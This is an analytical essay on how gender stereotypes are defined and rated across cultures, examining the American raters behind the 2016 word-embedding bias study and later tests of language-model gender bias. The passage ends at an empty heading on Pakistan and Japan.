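# Cultural differences in judging gender stereotypes, and whether one country's raters can set the standard for bias in language models

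## What a gender stereotype is, and what it means to call a model biased

Gender stereotypes are generalised beliefs about women and men that are widely known or held in a society, such as that women are caring or that men are good with machines. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn many of these associations from the enormous collections of human writing they are trained on. Researchers who want to measure this often pay raters to judge which associations are stereotypes. They then publish the rated items as a benchmark, a dataset that others can use to test their own models. Many influential benchmarks used raters from the United States only. Gender stereotypes differ between societies, so the choice of raters partly determines which outputs count as biased.

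Suppose a user gives a model the opening of a story about a secretary, and the model nearly always continues with "she". Someone has to judge whether that is a stereotype, a fact or a fault. Raters from the society in question can help with part of this, because they are well placed to say what people there believe about secretaries. But their reports don't settle whether anything is wrong with the output.

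### How a program comes to link a job with a sex

The mechanism is easiest to see in an older technology. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers learned from text, so that related words lie close together. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding that covers three million English words and phrases, with 300 numbers for each, all learned from Google News articles. Subtracting one word's list from another's captures something of the relation between them. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the difference between "king" and "queen", which looks like a small triumph of automatic learning. By the same arithmetic,

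$$\overrightarrow{\text{man}} - \overrightarrow{\text{woman}} \approx \overrightarrow{\text{computer programmer}} - \overrightarrow{\text{homemaker}}.$$

The embedding places "nurse" nearer to the female words because it draws on the wider pattern of words that "nurse" shares with other terms. Nobody wrote a rule about gender into the program, and counting adjacent words would not produce this link. Writers use the phrase "male nurse" several times as often as "female nurse", because people tend to leave the expected case unsaid, so such a count would associate nurses with men.

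A modern language model learns from text in a comparable way, by being trained to predict the next word from the words before it. If "she" follows "secretary" in the training text more often than "he" does, the model will tend to give "she" the higher probability. Developers then train the model further on examples of good and bad answers, which can weaken the association, hide it in some kinds of output or reverse it.

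### What counts as a stereotype

The philosopher Lawrence Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, distinguishes cultural stereotypes from those an individual forms privately. A cultural stereotype is an image of a group that people in a society widely hold, and that others there recognise even if they do not hold it. To illustrate the private kind, Blum imagines Jim, who meets a few dishonest Finnish-Americans and then expects all of them to be dishonest, although American culture has no such stereotype. When raters answer for their society, they are reporting on cultural stereotypes, so a rating based on a private one like Jim's would be an error in the data.

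A stereotype differs from an association that is part of a word's meaning. "Queen" goes with "woman" by definition, and Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep that association in the embedding while removing the one between "receptionist" and "female". Associating "secretary" with women is also a stereotype, because nothing in the word's meaning requires a woman.

A stereotype also differs from a statistic, though the two are harder to separate. For the United States in 2023, Data USA's *Secretaries and administrative assistants, except legal, medical, and executive* gives a workforce of 2.22 million with average pay of $43,499. Men in the job averaged $54,389 and women $42,709, which implies that about 93% of these secretaries were women. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 75.5 million employed women that year, so fewer than 3 in 100 of them did this work. "Secretaries are women"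 is therefore close to true, while "women are secretaries" is far from it. If a test item only pairs "secretary" with "she", we can't tell which of these claims a rater has in mind.

On Blum's account, prejudice involves a negative feeling towards a group and a disposition to value its members less, and a person can stereotype without either. An employer who assumes that women make the best secretaries may think highly of women and still never consider one for a different post.

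Psychologists and philosophers also distinguish descriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about how women and men are, from prescriptive ones, which are beliefs about how they should be. The wording of a stereotype doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Erin Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, mentions a father who tells his weeping son that boys don't cry, which is worded as a description but works as an order. *An Account of Normative Stereotyping* links prescriptive stereotypes to a form of discrimination in which people suffer because others see them as failing to be proper members of their group. For example, a male secretary will surprise people in a society that believes secretaries are women, and he may also be treated badly if that society believes they should be.

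Knowing that a stereotype exists in one's society (awareness) is different from believing it (endorsement). Blum takes this distinction from the psychologist Patricia Devine, who found that people in the same society agree closely about what its stereotypes are, whatever they personally believe. Devine and a colleague criticised a famous 1933 study of American stereotypes because its instructions didn't make clear whether participants should report their own beliefs or their knowledge of the culture. Any rating task can have the same ambiguity. If the question is about awareness, a rater who thinks the link between women and secretarial work is nonsense should still mark it as a stereotype.

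Stereotypes also change over time, so ratings describe a society only at the time they were collected. Blum discusses historical studies of white Americans' stereotypes of Black people. In 1933 the most common trait was "superstitious". Later studies did not find it at all, and by 1995 the most common trait was "athletic", which the 1933 study had not recorded.

### Whether a stereotype can be true

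Blum uses "stereotype" only for false or misleading generalisations that people hold onto despite evidence against them, by overlooking counterexamples or treating them as exceptions. Suppose someone grows up believing that people from the American Midwest are unfriendly, goes there, finds them about as friendly as anybody else and drops the belief. By Blum's definition, that belief was a false generalisation but not a stereotype.

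Blum derives from these two conditions moral defects that all stereotyping shares. Stereotyping keeps people from seeing the members of a group as individuals and from noticing variety within the group, and it makes the group seem more alien than it is. Flattering stereotypes have these defects too. How bad a particular stereotype is also depends on its content and history.

Blum rejects the common claim that stereotypes contain a kernel of truth. Comparative statistics about groups can be sound and important, for example as evidence of injustice, but they are usually far weaker than the stereotypes they supposedly support. A stereotype implies that a trait belongs to at least a large majority of the group. So for Blum, the 93% figure is not a stereotype, and it does not support the broader idea that women are assistants by disposition. This account fits people better than software, because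 resistance to evidence is a feature of the person who holds a belief. We can still ask whether a model's output matches a cultural stereotype without assuming that the model has beliefs.

Beeghly thinks the definition of a stereotype should not require it to be false. Her main argument relies on generics, sentences such as "women are empathetic" that contain no "all", "most" or "some". Linguists disagree about when such sentences are true. She cites Ariel Cohen's proposal that some generics are true if at least half of the group has the trait, and others are true if members of the group have it more often than non-members do. In the United States, fewer than 3% of employed women were secretaries in 2023, compared with about 0.2% of employed men, so "women are secretaries" fails the first test but passes the second. If stereotypes are generics, some of them will be true.

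The philosopher Sally Haslanger, whom Beeghly discusses, grants that "women are submissive" may be accurate where men dominate, but objects that it falsely suggests women are submissive by nature. Beeghly answers that people explain differences between the sexes in many ways, including by upbringing, so we cannot assume that every use of a stereotype implies a biological explanation. This seems right about what people believe, but some listeners may still take the sentence as a claim about women's nature, as Haslanger's objection suggests.

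Beeghly also has a practical reason. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the US Supreme Court considered a law that made it harder for unmarried American fathers than for unmarried American mothers to pass citizenship to a child born abroad. The government argued that mothers are more likely to form close bonds with their children. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, accepted this as plainly true and therefore not a stereotype. Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that a stereotype can be true of many or even most individuals and still be an impermissible basis for law. For Beeghly, the case shows that when accurate generalisations don't count as stereotypes, they escape moral scrutiny. She proposes that cultural stereotypes are controlling images, which regulate how people see and treat the members of a group. On this view, the link between women and secretarial work is a stereotype whatever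 the employment figures are, and showing that it does harm requires a separate argument.

Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, reports that Beeghly's later book keeps the definition broad: to stereotype a group is simply to characterise it as a collective entity. On this account, stereotyping can be wrong in many ways, and no single objection covers every case. Beeghly gives much weight to the testimony of people who have experienced stereotyping. Puddifoot doubts that this can resolve disputes, because nearly everyone has experienced stereotyping in so broad a sense, and deciding in advance whose experience counts most seems to presuppose an answer to what makes stereotyping wrong. Choosing raters to decide which of a model's outputs are objectionable raises the same difficulty.

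If the aim is only to find out which stereotypes exist, a definition that leaves truth aside is easier to use. Raters can say whether people around them associate secretaries with women, but most would have to look up how accurate that association is.

### Four reference points for bias

"Bias" is harder to define than "stereotype", partly because some writers use it as a criticism and others do not. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, compares two philosophical theories. On the functional account, a bias is whatever guides a system towards one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Such a bias can be useful. Human vision, for example, relies on the assumption that light comes from above, and without some such assumption it could not turn a flat retinal image into a scene with depth. The other theory, due to Thomas Kelly, treats bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or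 standard of correctness. Kelly also allows for a sense of the word that carries no criticism, as in "a biased coin", but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a separate sense of this kind.

For measuring language models, bias can be defined as a departure of the output from a reference point, provided that the reference point is named. Without one the definition is empty, and choosing one is already a substantive decision. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) notes that a definition of bias as deviation from a standard "still carries in the idea of the standard". Four candidates recur, and the secretary example can illustrate all of them. In this example, a model continues stories about secretaries with "she" 80 times in 100 and with "he" the other 20. These figures and the ones for the two countries below are invented.

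| Reference point | What it requires | Verdict on 80% "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of the sexes | 50% "she" | Leans towards women by 30 points |
| Actual statistics (US, 2023) | About 93% "she" | Leans towards men by about 13 points |
| Local beliefs, country A (people guess that 80% of secretaries are women) | 80% "she" | No bias |
| Local beliefs, country B (people guess 60%) | 60% "she" | Leans towards women by 20 points |
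| A moral norm | No fixed percentage | Depends on what the output does to people |

One unchanged output comes out as biased towards women, biased towards men and unbiased. None of these verdicts contains a mistake.

Equal treatment is the goal that Bolukbasi and colleagues set for gender-neutral words. They scaled every word's list of numbers to length 1, so a word $w$ lies equally far from "he" and "she" exactly when

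$$\vec{w} \cdot (\overrightarrow{\text{he}} - \overrightarrow{\text{she}}) = 0.$$

The condition is simple and needs no survey. By design, it takes no account of facts about the world, which is an advantage in a program that ranks job applicants but a defect in one that is supposed to describe the labour market.

Workforce statistics are not a fully neutral standard, because somebody has to pick the country and the year. Somebody also has to decide what it means for a model to match them. A model that always wrote "she" would guess the gender of American secretaries correctly most often, while a model whose stories mirrored the workforce would write "he" about 7 times in 100.

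The answers of people in the country where a model is used can be called a local baseline. Those answers might be estimates of how many secretaries are women, reports of what people in general think, or opinions about who ought to do the job, and the three need not agree. Kelly's theory requires a genuine norm, and what most people in a country believe is on its face only a convention. Departing from it would be a bias in Kelly's sense only if there were some further reason why a model ought to match local opinion.

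A moral norm instead concerns consequences and respect for persons, and it may require different outputs in different uses. If a hiring program marks down a man who applies for a secretarial post, the accuracy of the 93% figure does not excuse it, for roughly the reason O'Connor gave. Unequal treatment can also be right. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) describe a hypothetical model that prioritizes older adults and young children for flu vaccination. The model treats people unequally by age, but Ghosh and Wilson see nothing unjust in that.

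Whether a test finds bias in a model, and the direction of any bias, can depend on how the test is designed. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten published or purpose-built tests of occupational gender bias on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were leading models at the time. Eight of the tests detected bias. On the other two, which ask about stereotypes most directly, the models nearly always gave neutral answers such as "unknown". Most tests that forced a decision, such as a choice between two equally good job candidates, showed bias in favour of women, whereas the models' free writing still followed conventional stereotypes. The tests agreed no better than chance on which models were more biased, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

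The study covered so few models that it could have missed weak agreement between the tests. But adding six weaker models made several of the tests more reliable without making their rankings agree, so it is more likely that the tests measure different things. Guey and colleagues compared tests and did not vary the reference point, but their items covered 40 occupations "with their conventional stereotype directions", and such conventions always belong to a particular society.

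### How researchers have used the word

Researchers on language technology were slow to say which reference point they meant. In 2020 Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias and found that most did not engage critically with what bias is. Sixteen per cent gave only vague motivations or none, and 32 per cent had motivations that were not apparently ethical and often concerned the system's performance. Thirty papers gave the unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour of a system is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

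The survey became widely known, but papers continued to leave bias undefined. Ghosh and Wilson read 189 papers from ten years of research and found that 155 of them, or 82%, gave no working definition of bias in words. Of these, 61 offered examples and the other 94 offered only a formula or a metric. A formula is precise, but choosing one can settle what counts as bias without anyone noticing. One paper they quote measures gender bias in image search by the difference between the number of pictures of each gender. That makes equal numbers the reference point for everyone, including secretaries, but readers have to work this out from the formula. Ghosh and Wilson found only three papers that defined bias with explicit reference to the 2020 advice.

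A small sample suggests that work on culture has a similar weakness. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, examined 20 papers from 2025 and concluded that this literature fails to define bias accurately. One of the papers, which measures how much Arabic and English models favour Western culture, gives examples of bias but no concrete definition. The definitions that papers do offer vary a good deal. Some define bias as performing worse on non-Western material, others as giving answers that violate local values, and one as giving Indian job seekers lower scores than British ones for their style of speech.

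Gender remains the usual test case, appearing in 151 of the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson read. Of those 151, 37 dealt only with gender and occupations. Ghosh and Wilson note that this kind of research often uses American employment data to establish who does which job.

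## The 2016 study that used American raters to judge word analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that their news-trained embedding linked "homemaker" with women and "computer programmer" with men. They then wrote a program to list the word pairs whose relationship was most like that between "she" and "he", and paid people in the United States to judge how many of these associations were stereotypes.

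### From "she" and "he" to 150 word pairs

Each word's list of numbers is like an arrow from a common starting point, and subtracting the arrow for "he" from the arrow for "she" gives a direction from male to female. Every other word has a position along that direction. Among occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian furthest towards "she", and maestro, skipper, protégé and philosopher furthest towards "he".

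The researchers compared this ordering with people's judgements. Ten raters said whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between the embedding's order and the raters' order was 0.51, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The researchers call this a strong correlation, though "moderate" seems fairer. The embedding's order correlated more closely, at 0.81, with that of a second embedding, which a different algorithm had learned from web pages.

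To look beyond occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues scored pairs of words $x$ and $y$ by how well they complete the analogy "she is to $x$ as he is to $y$":

$$S(x,y)=\begin{cases}\cos\left(\overrightarrow{\text{she}}-\overrightarrow{\text{he}},\ \vec{x}-\vec{y}\right) & \text{if } \|\vec{x}-\vec{y}\|\le 1\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The cosine is 1 when the step from $y$ to $x$ points in the same direction as the step from "he" to "she", and 0 when they are at right angles. The condition on the right keeps the words related in meaning. Every arrow has length 1, so the squared distance between two words is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their arrows, and a distance of at most 1 means an angle of at most 60 degrees.

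Without this limit, the formula's best female partner for the vast majority of words would be "her", because "her" is so much more feminine than a word picked at random. An older formula, which looks for two words whose difference comes closest to the difference between "she" and "he", instead favours words that are nearly the same. Its top results included "seventh inning" with "eighth inning".

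The program searched 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases and kept the 150 pairs with the highest scores. Some were matters of definition, such as queen:king. Others were sewing:carpentry, nurse:surgeon and cupcakes:pizzas. (The female-side word comes first here and below, unless the text says otherwise.)

### The votes

Ten US-based raters from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged each pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues say they asked two yes/no questions, whether the pair makes sense as an analogy and whether it reflects a gender stereotype. They report that raters judged 72 of the 150 pairs appropriate and 29, or 19%, stereotyped, while about a third were neither. They then altered the embedding to remove gender from most of its words and had raters judge 150 new pairs generated from it, and the stereotyped share fell to 6%.

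The paper's appendix gives the votes for every pair. These are a few from the original embedding:

| Pair (she : he) | Votes for "stereotype" | Votes for "appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| midwife : doctor | 10 | 1 |
| sewing : carpentry | 9 | 2 |
| softball : baseball | 8 | 4 |
| netball : rugby | 6 | 0 |
| hairdresser : barber | 5 | 6 |
| gown : blazer | 5 | 6 |
| headscarf : turban | 1 | 6 |
| queen : king | 0 | 10 |

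It is unclear what the raters took "appropriate" to mean. The instructions asked which analogies were stereotypes and which were appropriate, but the checkboxes on the printed form are for "stereotypes" and "nonsensical". Midwife:doctor makes sense as an analogy, but only one rater in ten judged it appropriate. Most raters seem to have understood the word as the opposite of "stereotype", so the 72 appropriate pairs are probably the inoffensive ones rather than all the ones that make sense.

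The threshold is also unclear. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that a pair counted as stereotyped if at least five of the ten raters marked it. They call this a majority, although five out of ten is a tie. But their table has 38 pairs with five or more stereotype votes and 29 with six or more, so the published 19% appears to use a threshold of six. A threshold of five would have given 25%. For the altered embedding, the figures are 6% (9 pairs) with a threshold of six and 9% (13 pairs) with a threshold of five. The share drops by about two thirds either way, so the main comparison still holds.

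Hairdresser:barber and gown:blazer each received five votes as stereotypes and six as appropriate, so both pairs qualify for both labels under the five-vote rule. The paper lists hairdresser:barber among its examples of stereotypes. Perhaps both labels are right for that pair. Barbers traditionally cut men's hair, almost by definition, while the idea that hairdressers are women is a stereotype. A form that treats the two labels as alternatives doesn't suit such a pair.

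Some of the votes look like noise. One pair from the altered embedding was ma:na, which has no evident meaning. Seven raters called it a stereotype, and eight called it appropriate.

The instructions may have influenced the raters too. One of their two examples of a stereotype was that doctor is to man as nurse is to woman. Of the seven pairs that at least nine raters marked as stereotypes, four were medical: midwife:doctor, registered nurse:physician, nurse:surgeon and pediatrician:orthopedic surgeon. Americans surely knew the stereotype about nurses already, so the example probably didn't create these votes. But the near-unanimity on these pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters had just read a similar example. The other example was that tall is to man as short is to woman. Men are taller than women on average, so raters who followed this example would mark a generalisation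 as a stereotype even if it had a basis in fact.

### Why the raters were American

Bolukbasi and colleagues say they used raters in one country "to maintain homogeneity and reproducibility" as far as paid online work allows. This is a normal precaution in an experiment. People who share a background will probably disagree less, so ten votes give a steadier result, and another team can recruit a similar group to check it. But a steady result doesn't show that a stereotype exists in other countries, because ten Americans could agree just as closely about one found only in the United States.

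The other reason for using American raters was that analogies, stereotypes and biases are "heavily influenced by culture". *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, an earlier workshop paper by the same team (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), gives the same reason in the phrase "Since biases are cultural". If stereotypes depend on culture, nobody can interpret a rating without knowing where the rater lives, so Bolukbasi and colleagues had good reason to name the country, as they did. There is also reason to doubt that raters elsewhere would have picked the same 29 pairs. The paper cites psychologists who found both similarities and differences between cultures, but without raters from a second country, the study cannot show how much of the 19% is common across cultures.

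The researchers asked raters about stereotypes rather than biases because "gender associations vary by culture and person". They defined a bias as an association that an individual might hold, and a stereotype as a bias that is widespread in a group. They expected answers about stereotypes to be more consistent, and thought people might feel more comfortable rating their culture's stereotypes than discussing their own biases. They wanted to measure awareness of stereotypes, not endorsement. But the form asked "Which analogies are stereotypes?" without mentioning any country or culture, so raters had to work out that they should answer for the society around them.

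Since the question was about awareness, ten votes for midwife:doctor are good evidence that Americans know this stereotype, but not that an embedding should lack it. Bolukbasi and colleagues argued for that separately, without mentioning the raters, so readers in any country can judge the argument without knowing how Americans rated the analogies. They imagine a search engine that uses an embedding to find the web pages of computer science students at one university. If two pages differ only in the names John and Mary, and the embedding places "John" nearer to computing terms, the engine will rank John's page higher and make it a little harder for women to become known in the field. They grant that the original associations might be statistically useful in some applications, but recommend erring "on the side of neutrality".

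### Pairs that need local knowledge

Several of the 150 pairs would be hard to judge without knowing a particular country. American schools and colleges usually offer softball to girls and baseball to boys. Of the ten raters, eight called softball:baseball a stereotype and four called it appropriate, so at least two chose both. Both answers make sense, because the pair describes how American sport is organised and also what people think suits each sex. In countries where few people play either game, raters might have no stereotype to report.

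Netball:rugby has the reverse problem. Netball is a relative of basketball that mostly women play, in Britain, Australia, Jamaica and other Commonwealth countries, and few Americans have watched a match. Six of the ten raters still called the pair a stereotype. Some may have known the game, and others could have guessed from "rugby" and from the form being about gender. Either way, they were judging another society's stereotype. The pairs also include words such as "mums" and "blokes", so the embedding evidently learned some of its associations from news text that came from outside the raters' own country.

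Six of the American raters found the pair headscarf:turban appropriate, and only one called it a stereotype. Most seem to have seen it as a plain match between women's and men's clothing. But some Sikh women wear turbans, and in several countries the headscarf is the subject of laws and bitter political argument. Raters in those countries might have judged the pair differently.

The workshop paper has starker examples among the 1,000 pairs its team generated. Ten American raters again judged each pair, and 21% of the judgements were that a pair was stereotypical. The pairs that all ten raters marked as stereotypical included Home Depot:JC Penney, Hummer:minivan and Sopranos:Real Housewives, with the male side first this time. To judge these, a person has to know an American hardware chain, a department store, two kinds of car and two television programmes. A unanimous vote can depend entirely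 on local knowledge, so agreement within one country is a poor guide to whether a stereotype exists in another.

### The list that determined what stayed

The raters measured the stereotypes in the embedding before and after the change. They had almost no influence on the change, which relied on a word list that Bolukbasi and colleagues put together.

The procedure that produced the 6% figure starts from a gender direction $g$, an arrow of length 1. It is close to the she-he direction, but combines ten pairs such as woman-man and daughter-son, because single words can mislead ("man" is also an exclamation and a verb). For every word that is supposed to be neutral, the procedure subtracts the part that lies along $g$ and stretches the remainder back to length 1:

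$$\vec{w}_{\text{new}}=\frac{\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g}{\left\|\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g\right\|}.$$

It also adjusts pairs such as "she" and "he" so that they differ only along $g$. A neutral word like "nurse" then lies equally close to both.

The method depends on which words count as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gender-specific words and treated the rest of the vocabulary as neutral. To make the list, they took every word whose definition in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, contained a term such as "woman", "man", "wife" or "husband". This gave them hundreds of words, which they went through by hand, keeping 218 that seemed to them clearly gender-specific. When in doubt, they called a word neutral. They acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective and should ideally suit the application.

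Their reasons for particular words show how culture affects these judgments. They said that people mostly associate "rabbi" with men, but that there are exceptions, since Reform Jewish congregations recognise women as rabbis. An Orthodox community might not accept those exceptions. They treated clothing as neutral, reasoning that people of every gender wear any given type, which is truer in some places than in others.

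The 218 words include "mother" and "king", but also "housewife", "dowry", "maid", "ballerina", "barbershop", "handyman" and "feminism". Some of these are defensible, since a housewife is by definition a woman and a dowry is property that a bride brings to a marriage. But these definitions reflect social arrangements. "Housewife" is gender-specific because English has a word for a woman who keeps house and no equally common one for a man who does. Nine of the ten raters had marked housewife:shopkeeper as a stereotype, but the procedure still did not remove the link between "housewife" and women.

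The list also limits which analogies can appear afterwards. If $x$ and $y$ are both neutral, neither has any component along $g$, so

$$(\vec{x}-\vec{y})\cdot g=0$$

and the pair scores zero. Only a pair with at least one word from the list can score higher. This explains some oddities among the 150 new pairs, such as deer:elk and elephant:lion, because "deer" and "lion" are on the list. It also explains the stereotypes that remained. All nine of the pairs behind the 6% contain a listed word, among them hostess:bartender, ballerina:dancer and maid:housekeeper. A pair like nurse:surgeon was mathematically unable to come back, whatever any rater thought of it. The fall from 19% to 6% is real, but the procedure guaranteed a good part of it.

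A different group of raters could therefore have changed both percentages without changing the altered embedding. In the workshop paper, however, American stereotypes directly shaped the result. The raters suggested 438 words that they thought likely to reflect gender stereotypes, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used 350 of them to specify which words the algorithm should correct. The later method depends less on the raters and more on five researchers and a dictionary.

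Other researchers borrowed these materials. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 much-cited papers on measuring bias and found that 7 of the papers had reused lists from earlier work. Bolukbasi and colleagues' lists were among the most popular. Antoniak and Mimno warn that hand-picked lists depend on researchers correcting for their own social biases, and that official sources of names and occupations tend to be American even when the text under study is not.

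### What the critics left standing

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argued in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that analogies had given a distorted picture of bias in embeddings. The usual analogy program takes three words and looks for a fourth, which can't be any of the three. It therefore can't return "doctor" for "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", even if "doctor" fits best. When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the usual method returned "doctor", and it returned "computer programmer" where the famous example has "homemaker".

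The experiment shows that "homemaker" was the best of the permitted answers, and that the most quoted result in this field depends a good deal on a rule in the software. It doesn't show that the embedding is free of bias, because without that rule the program tends to repeat one of the words it was given, so that man is to king as woman is to king. Removing the rule also cut its accuracy on a standard test of analogies from 74% to 21%.

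The 150 pairs are more reliable than the analogy in the paper's title. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that analogy with the usual three-word method. "Computer programmer" was too rare to be in the vocabulary they searched with their own formula, so the formula could not have produced it for raters to judge. Nissim and colleagues consider the formula much less open to subjective choice, because the researcher supplies only "she" and "he" and doesn't choose a third word such as "doctor". As an example of how much the choice of query and answer can matter, they cite a study of racial bias by Manzini and colleagues, who accidentally entered a query the wrong way round. Manzini and colleagues read down the list of candidate answers and still found one that seemed to confirm the bias they expected.

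The formula's output depends on its settings. Nissim and colleagues used it to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" under several settings. The original settings gave "midwife". A vocabulary half as large gave "nurse", and one twice as large gave "gynecologist". A slightly stricter limit on the distance between the two words gave "doctors". The formula also cannot pair a word with itself, so doctor:doctor could not have appeared on the list. The 19% is therefore the stereotyped share of the highest-scoring pairs of different words under one group of settings, not of everything the embedding has learned about gender.

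Nissim and colleagues have no doubt that embeddings contain human biases, and the better evidence for this doesn't involve analogies. Their criticism doesn't affect the correlation of 0.51 for occupations, which uses only the position of single words along the she-he direction. Nor does it affect another check in the 2016 study, in which raters suggested words that they considered stereotypically male or female. Of the 100 most frequent suggestions, 89% lay nearer to the pronoun that matched the stereotype. These were the most obvious cases, so a high figure is expected, but chance would give about 50%. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared associations in embeddings with census data and found that they track social trends in the United States. The evidence for gender associations in embeddings is strong, but these checks again compare them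 with American opinions or statistics.

The claim to have removed the bias has held up less well. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, call the stereotyped analogies "party tricks" and test for bias in another way. They took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words in the original embedding and, after the alteration, had a program sort them into two groups using only the words' closeness to one another. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the alteration. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a program that screens job applications could pick up on that. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of such indirect links. They had found "receptionist" much closer to "softball" than to "football", and estimated that gender accounted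 for 67% of its similarity to "softball". But their raters saw only pairs that differed along the she-he direction, so they could not have noticed the bias that remained elsewhere.

### How testing has changed

The 2016 study's method is now outdated. Language models compute a new list of numbers for a word in every sentence, rather than giving it one fixed list, so arithmetic on single words has little use. Researchers now test what models predict and write.

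In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, the opening "The nurse said that" and measured the probability of the next word. "She" had a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of about 0.14 for "he" to "she". They define a perfectly unbiased model as one with a ratio of 1. This calculation uses equal treatment as its reference point and involves no raters, but somebody must first decide that "she" is the stereotypical continuation for nurses.

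Equal treatment is still a common reference point. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) defines an unbiased model as one that assigns each emotion equally often to women and men, partly because there are no objective facts about how emotions are distributed between the sexes. Other recent studies combine several kinds of evidence. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of which places models associate with women or men, asked the same question 30 times about each of 62 places, extracted the probabilities of gendered words, and had GPT-4 write 5,580 short stories. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) found that benchmarks for gender stereotypes were inconsistent with one another.

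The judgement about what counts as a stereotype is now often made before the test and built into its materials. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, showed ten models short phrases in the style of a schoolchild, such as ones about a favourite doll or a Superman action figure, and asked each model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. They took all 20 pairs of phrases unchanged from a 2024 study, including three control pairs that state the writer's gender. Scores ranged from 0, if the model always gave the stereotypical gender, to 1, if it always gave the opposite one.

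Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 went against the stereotype more often for the masculine phrases, although Claude's result did not hold without the control phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 went against it more often for the feminine phrases, and the other five models showed no clear difference. The ten models came from companies in the United States, France and China, and Bolzoni and Capraro scored them all against the same English phrases and the same idea of what girls and boys like.

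## How gender stereotypes differ between societies, and what they share

Long before anyone tested a language model, psychologists were collecting some evidence on whether raters in other countries would agree with American ones. They asked people in dozens of countries which traits go with women and which with men. In most countries, people see men as bolder and women as warmer. The size of the difference varies much more, and in a few countries part of the pattern disappears or reverses.

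### Three hundred adjectives

The psychologists John Williams and Deborah Best began the best-known of these projects in 1972. Guimond, Chatard and Lorenzi-Cioldi (2014), in *The social psychology of gender across cultures*, count 30 countries in it. Williams, Satterwhite and Best (1999), in *Pancultural Gender Stereotypes Revisited*, later analysed data from 25 of them, with about 100 university students in each, half of them women. For each of 300 adjectives, students reported whether people in their culture associated it more with men, more with women, or with neither in particular. This question tests awareness of stereotypes more clearly than the one Bolukbasi and colleagues put to their American raters, because their form did not mention culture.

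If $m$ students in a country chose men for an adjective and $f$ chose women, the adjective's score there is

$$M\% = 100 \times \frac{m}{m+f}.$$

Williams and Best counted an adjective as part of the male stereotype if it scored 67 or more and the female stereotype if it scored 33 or less, so at least twice as many students had to choose one sex as the other. Averaged over the 25 countries, 79 adjectives met the male cut-off and 56 met the female one, leaving 165 with no clear association. "Adventurous" and "forceful" averaged 93, "strong" 92 and "tough" 91, while "affectionate" averaged 10, "emotional" 12 and "superstitious" 13. "Masculine" (96) and "feminine" (8) had the most extreme scores, but these show only that the students understood the words.

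The formula ignores everyone who answered "neither". Suppose 10 students out of 100 choose men, 5 choose women and 85 see no difference. The score is 67, and the adjective counts as part of the male stereotype even though few students made that association. The scores therefore show which way an association leans, but a high score does not prove that most people in that society know of it.

In all 25 countries, the adjectives that students associated with men were stronger and more active than those they associated with women. The adjectives for men also expressed more dominance, autonomy and aggression, and those for women more deference and nurturance. Which set was more flattering varied between countries. Guimond and colleagues, borrowing from earlier work, summarise the usual stereotypes as women being "wonderful but weak" and men "bad but bold". *Catching up with wonderful women*, a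 re-analysis of data from 44 cultures, found that people rate women more favourably than men overall, but that the difference is smaller in more egalitarian societies, which suggests that a flattering stereotype is not a sign of equal standing.

Williams and colleagues call this pattern pancultural rather than universal, because it strictly applies only to the countries they studied. These did not include China, South Korea or any Arab country. They also considered whether translation into 14 languages could have distorted the results. The English list contains many near-synonyms, such as "steady", "stable" and "unexcitable", so one bad translation should have little effect. When students rated how favourable the adjectives were in seven other languages, their ratings correlated at 0.81 to 0.89 with American ones. That is reassuring, though a translated word can remain as favourable or unfavourable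 as the original and still lose its association with one sex.

People's descriptions of themselves only weakly match gender stereotypes. In 11 of the 14 countries in a related study, young men described themselves as stronger and more active than young women did, but the difference was quite small in most of those 11.

### Pakistan and Japan

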